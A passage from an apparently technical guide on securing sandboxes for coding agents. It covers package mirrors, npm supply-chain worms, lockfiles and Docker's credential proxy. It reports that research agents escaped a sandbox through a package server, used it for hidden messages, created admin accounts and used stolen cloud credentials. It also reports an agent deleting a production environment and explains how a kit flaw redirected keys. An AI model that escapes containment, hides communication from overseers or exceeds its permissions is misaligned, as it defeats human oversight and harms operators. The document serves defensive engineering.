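This also makes the often-repeated speed of the escape misleading. GitLab says an agent got out in about an hour. That may be true of the July run, but the hour doesn't include anything the model had already learned from training in an environment with known ways out.

The server's design mattered more in this incident than the speed of repair. OpenAI and JFrog acted quickly in early July, but it made little difference because agents found the next flaw within two days. Quick patching is useful, but the incident is weaker evidence than JFrog suggests for its view that speed of repair is now the leading factor in security.

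### The emergency measures and the lasting design

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It required every workload in that research environment to run in a microVM, and at first denied all of them outbound network access. It also cut the private links to the web cache and blocked Artifactory, then removed Artifactory from the environment.

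Of these measures, the microVM requirement would have done the least to prevent the escape, because the weakness, as The Stack noted, was in a package proxy that OpenAI had deliberately given the agents. Denying outbound access and removing Artifactory closed that route, but also stopped runs from installing anything not already in their image. OpenAI could accept that restriction in an emergency, but a build team can't work that way for long.

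The permanent design, which OpenAI was still implementing when it published the report, restores some of this access under tighter limits. High-risk code runs in virtual machines and is not allowed direct or transitive internet access, though particular workflows can use a service that supplies cached web content. Separate network controls apply at the sandbox and across the cluster's infrastructure. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing any supporting service that these runs can still contact, so that none offers an easier way around the controls.

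The two layers help only if they don't fail for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer has a 1 in 100 chance of having a gap an agent can use. If the gaps are independent, the chance that both layers have one is 1 in 10,000. But if both layers allow traffic to the same package server, and that server has open internet access, a single flaw in the server defeats both. The chance that both fail is then no lower than the chance of that flaw. This shared dependence is why OpenAI's work on supporting services matters at least as much as the second firewall.

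### Is this only hindsight?

OpenAI says that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, the security consultant Jen Waltz similarly argues that the sandbox worked as designed and that the failure was in the environment around it.

Nobody could have listed the particular flaws in advance. Package servers with a shared login are common, and an internal mirror is safer than letting every container contact public registries directly. Few designers would have planned for the amount of effort involved, which JFrog puts at 3 million GPU hours for the full chain of events.

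The analysis above doesn't depend on knowing the flaws, because the shared login, the write access and the server's internet connection were all visible in the configuration from the start. Horatau compares this with web browsers, whose designers assume that an attacker will eventually break the sandbox and limit the damage in advance. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of sharing as little machinery as possible dates from 1975. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance rightly told TechTarget that he saw "a sandbox with a hole", but he apparently thought it was unmonitored, which is not quite right. An alert fired on 27 June, and staff correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network, but they let the run continue. From that date, the problem was no longer visible only in hindsight, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals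 should have triggered a faster response.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warned in September of reports that attackers were already exploiting another Artifactory flaw. Other package servers are also large programs that parse complicated files from strangers, so anyone building a sandbox now should assume that a capable agent can take over any package server it is allowed to contact.

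### Building an exit that holds

If the package server may fall, the safest server is one whose capture gains the agent almost nothing.

| Source of packages | What it does for a run in normal use | What a run gains by taking it over |
|---|---|---|
| Caching server with open internet access | Fetches any package on request | The whole internet |
| Caching server limited to certain registries | Fetches packages from those registries | Those registries, including any accounts it can log in to |
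| Static mirror with no outgoing connections | Hands over files it already has | The files on the mirror |

A **static mirror** splits the work between two machines. An importer with internet access downloads the packages on an approved list, checks each against its recorded checksum and saves it to storage. A plain web server with read-only access to that storage then serves the files to the runs. The server has no upload function, administration pages or code for fetching anything. Python's installer, pip, can work from an ordinary folder of files. npm also needs descriptions of each package in npm's format, so the importer has to save those too.

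Runs must have no connection to the importer and no control over its list, even indirectly. If the importer automatically read the dependency file in the agent's branch, the agent could make it request any package name, and a made-up name can carry a secret out to the registry. New entries should therefore wait for approval by a person or a separate job with strict rules. The main drawback is that an agent that needs an unlisted package has to stop and ask, which is a nuisance for a team that adds libraries every day but hardly matters for one that mostly fixes bugs. Approval also has to consider what is in the package, because the mirror copies malicious packages too.

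**General fetching** should be off on every service that a run can contact, not just the package server, so that no service connects to an address chosen by a run. If runs need documentation from the web, the importer can save those pages too. Filtering by domain name is weaker, because an approved server may pass data on. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, October 2026) reported a flaw of this kind in the domain filter of Vercel's sandbox, which Vercel had not yet fixed.

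**A credential for each run** is still useful with a static mirror. The build host can issue it when the run starts and revoke it when the run ends. If the mirror holds only public packages, the credential mainly ties each request to a run. If it also holds private packages, the credential should give access only to the private ones the project uses.

**The firewall** has to be outside the run, where root inside the run can't change it. On a Linux gateway that gives each microVM its own network interface, with names such as `run1` and `run2`, the rules for forwarded traffic can be very short:

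```
table inet build_exit {
  chain forward {
    type filter hook forward priority 0; policy drop;
    ct state established,related accept
    iifname "run*" ip daddr 10.20.0.5 tcp dport 443 accept
  }
}
```

The gateway drops all traffic by default. The last rule lets runs open encrypted web connections to the mirror, at 10.20.0.5 in this example, and the rule before it lets replies back. No rule lets the mirror open connections, so a compromised mirror can't contact the internet, and no rule lets one run contact another. The gateway needs similar rules for traffic addressed to itself. Runs can find the mirror through a fixed entry in their hosts file, so the gateway doesn't have to allow name lookups, which can also carry data out.

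A second layer, such as the cloud provider's own network rules, should repeat the restriction under a different administrator account. The credentials for both layers must stay off the build host and the mirror. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used stolen cloud credentials to reconfigure the network boundary, creating load balancers that faced the public internet and potentially exposed part of the internal environment.

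These rules don't cover the connection to the model. If the agent program runs inside the sandbox, that connection needs a token-checking proxy like the one Anthropic added after the Claude Cowork case. It is tidier to run the agent program outside the sandbox and send only its shell commands into the microVM.

Such a narrow exit is easier to monitor because normal traffic varies little. GitLab suggests alerts for long connections, large outgoing transfers, repeated requests for packages that don't exist, and any call to an administrative function. Someone also needs the authority to stop the run. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

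The team should also test the exit from inside an ordinary run. A small script can try to open an outside website, upload a file to the mirror and contact another run, and it should raise an alarm if any attempt succeeds. OpenAI notes that security gaps often come from several unrelated changes over days or weeks, so the script should run every day, not just when someone edits the firewall.

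## What the npm worms showed about package sources

A static mirror can keep a run off the internet, but it also delivers any malicious package copied onto it. That danger became hard to ignore in September 2025, when a worm known as Shai-Hulud (a program that copies itself from one victim to the next) spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. A second version followed on 24 November, and related attacks continued in 2026.

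### How the worms spread

The September worm started with the package @ctrl/tinycolor, according to CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025). When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) lists the targets as GitHub access tokens and keys for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. The worm then logged in to npm as that developer to spread further, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025). On 23 September, Singapore's agency reported over 180 infected packages and CISA reported over 500.

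The November worm ran from an install script, which is code that runs automatically when someone installs a package. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Posthog/Cli package* (2025) places the theft in the pre-install phase, before the package is in place. The worm could therefore steal a build host's credentials before the first test started, even if the project never used the package.

Datadog Security Labs found that the worm sent stolen credentials to public GitHub repositories and could spread without a server run by the attackers. An egress allowlist that included GitHub would therefore have allowed this traffic. Datadog estimated that over 500 GitHub users in more than 150 organizations lost data, and called this a lower bound. Trigger.dev, a software company hit by the worm, reports that it affected over 500 packages and 25,000 repositories in total.

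The infected versions didn't stay up for long. The analytics company PostHog had infected packages on npm from 04:11 to 09:30 UTC, according to ilert's *Postmortem Library*. Seventeen hijacked packages from Postman, which makes API testing tools, were available for about six hours, according to Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis*. But Datadog saw newly infected packages until 18:00, and a Trigger.dev engineer installed one at about 20:27. The engineer's stolen credentials gave the attackers access to Trigger.dev's GitHub organization, but the company's published packages weren't infected.

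### The attacks of 2026

On 31 March 2026, an attacker took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a widely used library for web requests, and published two malicious versions. Both versions depended on another package that installed a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the machine.

A campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud began on 29 April, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. It started with packages related to the software company SAP, and on 11 May it reached TanStack, a family of libraries for building websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, one of which had more than 12 million downloads a week. The security company Socket told anyone who had installed them to replace their npm tokens first, then their GitHub and Amazon cloud credentials.

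The attackers in this campaign hijacked legitimate release pipelines, so the bad versions came from the projects' own automation. That weakens checking how a version was published, a defense many people had hoped for. The package manager pnpm, an alternative to npm's own tool, has an optional rule that refuses a version with weaker proof of origin than an earlier one. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested this rule retrospectively on 41 malicious versions from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. It flagged 17, but the attackers could have got 15 of those past it by adding proof of origin. The rule also blocked some legitimate security fixes that maintainers had published by hand.

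### What agents add

None of these attacks needed a coding agent, but agents often add packages that nobody asked for. For *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) wrote 60 tasks that each described a feature without mentioning a package. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, added a dependency in 146 of 180 runs. OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did so in 139 of 180.

Agents also follow a project's setup instructions with little suspicion. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) planted bad instructions in the documentation of test projects and told agents to install everything, using nine combinations of model and agent program. The agents nearly always caught obvious misspellings of package names but sometimes missed plausible variants. Almost every combination installed packages from an untrusted registry if the documentation named one.

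A better model is not enough to fix this. With one untrusted registry, the same model caught the problem in all 10 runs under one agent program but in only 9 of 30 under another. With a different registry, the second program did better. One agent installed a misspelled package and could later describe in detail the checks it had skipped. Bagmar and Saraf closed most of the gap with an ordinary program that checks the name, source and version before installation.

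### Invented package names

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker who notices can register the name and wait for someone to install it, a practice known as slopsquatting. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of such recommendations in *We Have a Package for You!*. They gave 16 models programming questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. They checked every package the models named against the registries' lists.

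Spracklen and colleagues found that at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. They also reran 500 of the prompts that had produced an invented name, 10 times each. The name never came back in 39% of cases, but it came back every time in 43%, and an attacker can predict the names that recur.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on the same prompts. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist, and the one open model was no worse than the others. The five models had 104 invented names in common.

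Someone registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. If models mention registered names as often as other invented ones, about one mention in 1,800 (5% of 1.1%) is of a newly registered name, and most of those packages may be harmless. The risk is small for one installation but real for a company that runs thousands of agents. Churilov also found that the models still suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware.

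These tests did not let the models look anything up. An agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can correct itself, so its rate of bad installs should be lower. Small models that run on a developer's own computer may do much worse. In tests of eight models, some very small, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that 24.7% of recommended Python packages did not exist. Giving the models reference material cut this to 11.5%.

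Checking that a package name exists cannot stop slopsquatting, because the attacker has already registered the name. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names that small local models invented were already on PyPI, Python's public registry, as low-quality or lookalike packages. The check needs to compare the name against a list of packages that someone has deliberately chosen.

### Lockfiles and install scripts

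A **lockfile** records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a hash, a short value computed from the package's contents. If a file on the mirror changes, its hash no longer matches and the installation stops. A build from a lockfile written before 04:11 on 24 November 2025 would not have installed that day's bad versions. Hashes also catch tampering on the package server, which OpenAI's agents might have attempted with their write access in July 2026.

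A lockfile can record a compromised version if someone creates or updates it while that version is available. An agent that adds a package also updates the lockfile, so reviewers should check new lockfile entries as carefully as new code. For npm, the build should use `npm ci`, which installs only what the lockfile lists and stops if the lockfile doesn't match the project's dependency list.

Build workflows need the same treatment. GitHub workflows often use actions, which are ready-made steps from other people's repositories. In all 60 of Sharma and colleagues' test runs without their checking tool, the agents referred to actions by a label such as `v4`. An action's owner can move that label to different code at any time, whereas a commit hash identifies one fixed version.

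**Disabling install scripts** would have stopped the November worm from running during installation. PostHog did this afterwards by moving to pnpm 10. Some packages need their scripts, for example to compile a component for the local machine, so a team has to allow those packages by name. The setting protects against careless installs, but an agent with a shell can turn scripts back on with a command-line option.

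It also stops helping as soon as the tests start. A test has to load a package in order to use it, and loading a JavaScript or Python package runs the code at the top of its main file. This harmless example prints a message as soon as any test imports it:

```js
console.log("This runs on import");
module.exports = { add: (a, b) => a + b };
```

Malware in the same place would run with access to everything the test process can reach. An attacker who knows that many teams disable install scripts only has to move the code there. On a build host, the tests usually start minutes after installation, so disabling scripts would delay such an attack only briefly. It is still worth doing, because it blocks attacks that rely on scripts and protects machines that only download packages.

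The relevant options differ between tools:

| Tool | Code that runs during installation | Hashes | Minimum age for new versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | `ignore-scripts` turns it off | In the lockfile | Available as a setting |
| pnpm | Off for dependencies since version 10, unless allowed by name | In the lockfile | One day by default since version 11, with gaps |
| pip | `--only-binary :all:` refuses packages that need building | `--require-hashes` makes them compulsory | Easiest to enforce on the mirror |
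| uv | `--no-build` refuses packages that need building | In the lockfile | Available as a setting |

pip and uv are tools for Python, where the risk during installation comes mostly from packages that arrive as source code and run their own build steps. A build team should set all of these explicitly, because defaults change between versions.

### How long a new version should wait

The registry removes most malicious versions within hours, so a build host can avoid them by refusing any version younger than a set age. The host can then install a malicious version only if it stays online longer than that age.

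Santos-Grueiro collected the removal times for the 41 malicious versions, which date from 2018 to 2026. The versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. The table shows the results of applying the rule to them and to the packages from the November worm.

| Malicious versions | Time online | One-day delay | Seven-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostHog, November 2025 | 5 hours 19 minutes | Excluded | Excluded |
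| Postman, November 2025 | About 6 hours | Excluded | Excluded |
| Four of eslint-config-prettier and one of @rspack/core | 1 to 2.5 days for four, unknown for one | None excluded | Four excluded |
| All 41 in the collection | Median 3.1 hours | 36 excluded | 40 excluded |

A one-day delay would also have protected the Trigger.dev engineer. The first malicious packages appeared at 04:11, so none of the attack's packages were more than about 16 hours old at 20:27.

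The remaining version in the collection has no known removal time, so we can't tell whether a seven-day delay would have been long enough. All the others were removed within 2.5 days, so a three-day delay would have worked as well against them as a seven-day one. Seven days was still the most common choice among early users of the delay in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 64.3% of setups with a general delay used seven days.

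Some margin is worth keeping because the 12 attacks in the collection are well documented and mostly hit popular packages, where someone notices trouble quickly. Santos-Grueiro also examined 4,229 malicious npm versions from a public database of security warnings. Only 76% had a warning within a day of publication, and 83% within a week. Warnings often come after the registry has removed a version, so the delay probably works better than these figures suggest, but it clearly misses some attacks on obscure packages.

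Even if everybody waits to install new versions, malware can still be found, because victims aren't the only ones who find it. Security companies scan new versions as they appear, and the delay gives them time to do so.

The delay also has to be strict. Since version 11, pnpm's default delay accepts a younger version when no version that is old enough matches the request. A newly registered package has only young versions, so the default doesn't block one registered under an invented name. If a team sets the delay itself, pnpm 11.1.3 and later enforce it without that exception and also check the versions already in the lockfile.

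### Urgent fixes and exceptions

A delay also holds back security fixes. On 29 April 2026, the maintainers of uuid, a library that generates unique identifiers, released fixes for a vulnerability in three older series. A build host with a seven-day delay would have refused them until 6 May. The main risk in that week is that the finished product may ship with the flaw. The agent's run is usually in less danger, because few attackers can reach a library inside a short test.

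Sharma and colleagues criticize delays in installing new releases. They worry more about old versions, which agents tend to remember from training. In their tests, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs that added a dependency, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Their tool, YUL, looks up each package in the public registry and blocks any choice that excludes the latest version. It moved the agents to the latest version in 93% of the outdated cases for Claude and 96% for DeepSeek.

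That result is impressive, but YUL's check conflicts with the lesson of the worms. During the hours when a malicious version is the latest, YUL would reject a safe older version and direct the agent to the malicious one. A build team can keep most of the benefit by having the check compare against the team's own mirror, so that "latest" means the newest version that has passed the delay.

Urgent fixes then need an exception, and it should name one exact version. In pnpm, a seven-day delay with one exception looks like this (the delay is in minutes):

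```yaml
minimumReleaseAge: 10080
minimumReleaseAgeExclude:
  - example-lib@2.4.1
```

Exempting a whole package is much riskier. The axios maintainers published version 0.30.3 and the attacker published 0.30.4, so a standing exception for axios would have admitted both. A shorter delay for small updates has a similar problem, since 0.30.4 looked like a small update. Dependabot supports separate delays for different sizes of update, but under 10% of the setups that Tanaka and colleagues examined used any given one.

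Whoever approves an exception should match the version to a published security advisory and look at what changed. The agent should not be able to approve its own exceptions, but it can normally edit the project file that contains the pnpm settings above. Enforcing the delay in the importer that fills the mirror is safer, because one rule there covers every tool and no run can change it.

### Approved packages from one source

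An **approved-package list** on the mirror handles invented names better than any check of the model's output. If an agent requests a package that isn't on the list, the installation fails, whether or not an attacker has registered the name. The list should contain exact versions and hashes, because if it contains only names, the importer will copy the next bad version of an approved package as soon as the delay ends.

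The failure message should clearly identify its source. YUL's messages recommended versions newer than DeepSeek's training data, and in 9 of 30 runs with GitHub actions the model treated the message as a possible prompt injection, though it usually accepted the advice in the end. Claude Code instructs its model to trust messages from such checks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not treat them as suspicious. The mirror blocks a package whether or not the agent trusts the message, but an agent that understands the refusal is more likely to ask for approval than to waste time on workarounds.

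**Private package names** need their own rule. An outsider can publish a package on a public registry under the same name as a company's internal package, and a build tool that checks both registries may pick the outsider's version. Bagmar and Saraf note that a researcher used this confusion to get into Apple, Microsoft and other companies. pip is prone to it when a team adds a second registry, because it gives both registries equal priority and picks the higher version number. uv by default stops at the first registry that has the name, so the private registry must come before the public one.

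The fix is to bind each private package name to the internal registry so that the package manager never looks for it elsewhere. npm can do this for all packages that share a company prefix. With pip, the simplest approach is to configure only the internal mirror, which holds the private packages and the approved public ones. An agent can override these settings from the command line, but the firewall around the run still blocks other registries. This is a much better defense against the bad setup instructions in Bagmar and Saraf's tests than relying on the model to detect them.

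Fetching dependencies before the agent starts removes most of the remaining opportunities for attack. The build host installs everything from the reviewed lockfile, then closes the connection to the mirror and starts the agent. OpenAI's hosted Codex works similarly.

The setup step needs to be as well isolated as the agent's own work. Codex removes secrets after setup, but the November worm stole secrets during installation, when they would still have been present. Setup should therefore run in the same kind of microVM, with no credential except a read-only login to the mirror. Package code also runs later, when the agent starts the tests, so the agent's run still needs its limits even if the agent installs nothing.

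Early fetching and mirrors also create copies that a registry can't delete. When npm removed the infected versions in November 2025, any copy in a company's mirror, build cache or saved machine image remained. For anyone who installed the infected PostHog package, GitLab's advisory recommends clearing the npm cache, deleting the installed packages and replacing all credentials. A team with a mirror should also have the importer check the mirror's stored versions against new malware advisories every day and delete any that match.

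## How Docker Sandboxes keeps credentials away from the agent

The npm worms spread by logging in with credentials they found on infected machines. A worm that finds no credentials can still sabotage the run, but it can't impersonate its victim elsewhere. Docker Sandboxes, which runs Claude Code, Codex and other agents in microVMs, tries to keep credentials away from such code by holding the real keys on the host, where a credential proxy adds them to approved requests.

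### One request, step by step

To let an agent call Anthropic's API, the developer types `sbx secret set anthropic` on the host before the run and enters the key, which Docker saves in the operating system's password store. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the agent sees only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. It puts the placeholder where the key would go and sends the request to `api.anthropic.com`.

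The proxy on the host intercepts the request and checks whether it matches a service declared in the agent's configuration. If it does, the proxy looks up the key, replaces the placeholder with it and forwards the request. Anthropic's server receives an ordinary authenticated request, and the agent gets the reply without holding the key.

The proxy has to decrypt a request before it can change it. Varlock's *Docker Sandboxes* notes that the sandbox trusts Docker's own certificate authority, which lets the proxy decrypt connections to the hosts where it adds credentials. In DZone's *docker sandbox isolation story*, a user found no keys or tokens in the sandbox's environment variables, even though the agent made authenticated requests throughout the session.

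Docker Sandboxes protects keys less well on build servers than on laptops. On a Linux machine without a desktop password store, Docker saves the keys in a file protected only by its permissions. The proxy also runs on the same host as the microVMs, so a flaw like PwnEscape, which leaked host memory, could expose the keys it is handling. On a laptop the keys are usually there anyway, but for a shared build host it is better to run the proxy on a separate machine.

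Docker can also fetch a key when the proxy needs it, by running a command on the host or getting the key from a password manager. Docker warns users to keep any script used for this outside folders that a sandbox can write to, because the agent could otherwise edit the script and the host would run the edited version.

Docker's stored keys are global by default, so every sandbox on the machine uses the same key unless the developer ties one to a named sandbox. A separate credential for each sandbox is the better default for a build host. *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) shows how an operator can set this up in Cloudflare's hosted sandboxes, which use a proxy similar to Docker's.

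Docker's placeholder credential doesn't expire, and any process in the sandbox can send it. If a malicious install script leaves a program running in the background, that program can keep making authenticated requests through Docker's proxy until the sandbox stops. The sandbox tool nono prevents this by giving each tool a placeholder that expires after the call, though this doesn't help against code that misbehaves during the call. Expiry also doesn't restrict where a key may be sent, and Docker got that restriction wrong.

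### How an approved kit could redirect a key

Users can extend Docker Sandboxes with kits, which are packaged agent configurations from a registry, a Git repository or a local folder. A kit lists the services it needs credentials for and the domains that should receive them. Since version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, Docker has asked the developer to approve these requests for third-party kits and saved the answer in a file.

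Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that the proxy ignored half of that answer. In Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, published on 30 November, he reports that a kit could obtain one legitimate approval and later send the developer's real key to an attacker. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) explains that Docker saved the approved domains but never read them back. When a request arrived, the software checked only that some approval existed for the service, then sent the key to whatever domains the current version of the kit listed.

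Kennedy tested this with a dummy Anthropic key. He approved a kit whose only destination was `api.anthropic.com`, then replaced it at the same address with a version that listed his own test server. The next sandbox started without a prompt, and the proxy delivered the key to his server. Deleting the sandbox and creating a new one didn't help, because the approval remained in effect. The log showed an allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a key. A new version of a kit could also add its own server to the sandbox's network allowlist without a prompt, so the allowlist wouldn't stop the key from reaching that server.

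The attack exploited a failure in authorization, and nothing escaped from the microVM. The developer had agreed that a kit could send the Anthropic key to Anthropic, but the proxy treated this as permission for the kit to use the key. The proxy became a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it held the key and let the kit set the destination.

The flaw affects every version from 0.43.0 up to but not including 0.55.0, on macOS, Windows and Linux. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* lists the 13 services that share the faulty code: Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. Kennedy tested only Anthropic. Nobody had reported an attack by 1 December, but the log records so little that a victim might not have noticed one. It isn't clear whether Docker's cloud sandboxes ever had the same problem.

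Kennedy rates the flaw's severity at 6.9 out of 10 on the newest version of the standard scale, slightly higher than Docker's 5.6, partly because they disagree on whether to count harm to the account behind the stolen key. Build teams have good reason to count it, because a typical developer's GitHub token can write to that developer's repositories, and losing control of those would be much worse than losing anything in the sandbox.

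Docker fixed the flaw on 30 November in version 0.55.0, which compares each destination with the approved list. It keeps separate lists for API keys and for OAuth, in which the user signs in and the service issues tokens. An approval that names no domains now counts as no approval. An earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials* had already said that users would get a new prompt whenever a kit asked for domains beyond the approved ones, so users who read it had good reason to think they were safe.

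Anyone who used third-party kits during those eleven weeks should upgrade and replace the keys those kits could use. On an unattended build host nobody can answer a prompt, so Docker starts the sandbox without the credential unless an approval already exists. An administrator can write one in advance:

```yaml
bindings:
  anthropic:
    apiKey:
      domains: [api.anthropic.com]
```

This file has to stay out of every folder that a sandbox can write to. It lists approvals by service, not by kit, so a second kit that requests the same service and domain apparently needs no new approval. The second kit could then use the key, although it couldn't redirect it.

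Teams should also treat kits as dependencies. Kennedy's test worked because the contents at a fixed address could change, as they can with the movable tags on GitHub actions. Using a reviewed copy in a local folder avoids this problem. Built-in agents carry the same risk. Since version 0.51.0, Docker has loaded them from published kits tagged `latest`, so their users depend on Docker to guard what that tag points to.

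Other credential proxies will probably have flaws of this kind, because they parse requests from hostile code and have to match names exactly. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists two more flaws from October. In one, code in the sandbox could add a second credential in another header, and the proxy forwarded both. The request might then log in to an attacker's account, as happened with Claude Cowork. In the other, a program could get real login tokens back by changing the capitalization of a host name, because one part of the proxy was case-sensitive and another wasn't.

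### Choosing what the credential can do

A proxy hides the key from the agent but doesn't reduce what the key allows. Those permissions depend on which credential the team puts behind the proxy, and the convenient one is often far too broad.

| Choice | Convenient | Narrower |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The developer's own login | An account that belongs to the agent |
| Repositories | All that the developer can open | The one in the task |
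| Reading and writing | One token for both | Read-only during the run, with a separate job to write |
| Lifetime | Months, or no expiry | An hour or less |
| Renewal | A refresh token beside the short-lived one | Renewal outside the sandbox |
| Signing and publishing | Keys on the build host | Keys on another machine |

**A separate identity** comes first because most other choices depend on it. Docker suggests supplying the GitHub credential with the command `gh auth token`, which prints the token from the developer's login. The agent then has all of that token's rights, and GitHub records the developer as the author of whatever the agent does. A team can instead register a GitHub App for its agents. The app's tokens expire after an hour and cover only the repositories and permissions the team has selected. The app takes an afternoon to set up, and the team can then revoke the agent's access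 without locking out a person. A separate identity for each run would be better still, as OpenAI's experience with a login shared by many runs showed.

A user's credentials can also be exposed before the sandbox starts. GitLab's agent platform runs a project's setup script outside the sandbox, where the script can see the tokens of whoever triggered the run. Anyone who can edit the script can therefore affect how other people's credentials are used. GitLab advises requiring a security reviewer to approve changes to the script.

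**Reading and writing** are easy to separate at the code server but awkward to separate in a proxy. Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* gives an example rule that passes only GET requests, the web's usual method for reading. This rule would break `git clone`, because git over HTTPS uses POST requests even to download code. A proxy for git has to check the address instead, allowing `git-upload-pack` (which serves downloads, despite its name) and refusing `git-receive-pack` (which accepts pushes). A read-only token has the same effect and is easier to get right. Most runs need only read access, because a separate job can submit the finished change.

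A short-lived key can still be abused if it leaks in public. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University planted decoy keys in 300 container images on public registries. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that in the first round of 100 images, the median time to first use of an AWS key was 51 seconds. Bots had tried all the AWS keys within 15 minutes, so a token that lasts an hour would still have been valid each time.

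The decoy AI keys are better evidence for expiry. Bots tested the OpenAI keys immediately, then left them almost idle for weeks. About a month after the last upload, somebody emptied an account within a day, using more than 18 million input tokens. The researchers suspect that thieves resell working keys and that the buyers use them later. A credential that expired after an hour would have been worthless by then. Expiry also protects against leaks of old copies in caches and logs, which are more likely on a build host.

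Narrow permissions also helped. In the second round, nobody spent anything with the OpenAI and Anthropic keys that had restricted permissions. The bots evidently recognized the restrictions and moved on to other keys. An attacker targeting a particular company might still use a restricted key.

A **refresh token** is a long-lived credential that a program trades for new short-lived ones. If it is in the sandbox, a thief can steal it and keep getting new credentials after the old ones expire. When the user signs in through OAuth, Docker's proxy normally keeps both the refresh token and the short-lived token on the host, but a kit can set the `passthrough` option to send the real tokens into the sandbox. A build team should refuse kits that use this option.

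**Signing keys** need extra care because code in the sandbox can use them even though it can't copy them. By default, Docker forwards the host's SSH agent, a program that holds SSH keys and signs data on request, though newer kits have to request forwarding. Code in the sandbox can then request signatures for as long as the sandbox runs. A malicious test could get a genuine signature in the developer's name on its own commit. On a build host, an administrator should turn forwarding off with the `ssh.agentForwardingEnabled` setting. The keys that sign and publish releases belong on a machine that runs no agents and accepts only reviewed changes.

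### Exchanging an identity for a short-lived token

A short-lived token has to come from somewhere, and storing a permanent key to request it only moves the problem. Many build services avoid this with OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for signed statements of identity. The build service vouches for the job, and the cloud provider decides what a job with that identity may do. A simplified statement looks like this:

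```json
{
  "iss": "builds.example.com",
  "sub": "repo:example-org/app:branch:main",
  "aud": "cloud-token-service",
  "exp": 1796472600
}
```

The four fields give the build service that issued the statement, the job it describes, the service meant to receive it, and its expiry time. The build service signs the statement with a private key that never leaves its own systems, and the job sends the signed statement to the cloud provider's token service.

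The provider checks the signature against the build service's public key, then checks the recipient and the expiry time. Next it compares the job's description with a rule the team wrote earlier, for example that only jobs on the main branch of `example-org/app` may read a certain storage folder. If everything matches, it returns a token with those rights, typically valid for an hour or less, without either side having stored a password for the other.

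The rule has to be specific. If it accepts any repository in `example-org`, a job in even the least important one can get the same token, and the signature check will pass because the statement is true. Docker made a similar mistake when it checked that an approval existed but not what it covered.

The exchange of an identity statement for a token should also happen outside the sandbox, because if the agent's shell can request identity statements, so can every package the agent installs. A program on the host can make the exchange and give the token to the proxy. With Docker, the team can register that program as the source of the secret. Docker caches the result for 55 minutes by default, so a token that lasts 15 minutes needs a shorter cache time.

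The main drawback of OIDC is that many services don't accept it, as Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) points out. Cloudflare sells the alternative, a proxy that adds ordinary keys, but its criticism is fair. The two work well together, with OIDC for the large clouds and stored keys behind the proxy for everything else.

### Misuse that a proxy lets through

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* describes a scheme for rating sandboxes by whether an agent can see, use or send out credentials. Docker's proxy is meant to stop an agent from seeing credentials or sending them out. It deliberately lets the agent use them, because the agent couldn't work otherwise.

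The proxy adds the credential to harmful requests as well as legitimate ones, so the agent can still delete a repository if the credential permits it. Docker's *coding agent horror stories the agent that deleted production* recounts how Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deleted an environment belonging to the company's Cost Explorer service in December 2025. Taking away an agent's permission to delete things would prevent this, but hiding the key would not.

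An agent under prompt injection can read private code through a permitted account and post it in a public comment through the same account, using only approved domains and valid credentials. Limiting the account to one repository reduces what the agent can read, and denying the account write access prevents the agent from posting the comment. For model providers, where the likely abuse is running up a bill, a spending cap on the key is more effective than any proxy rule.

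### Secrets in logs and test fixtures

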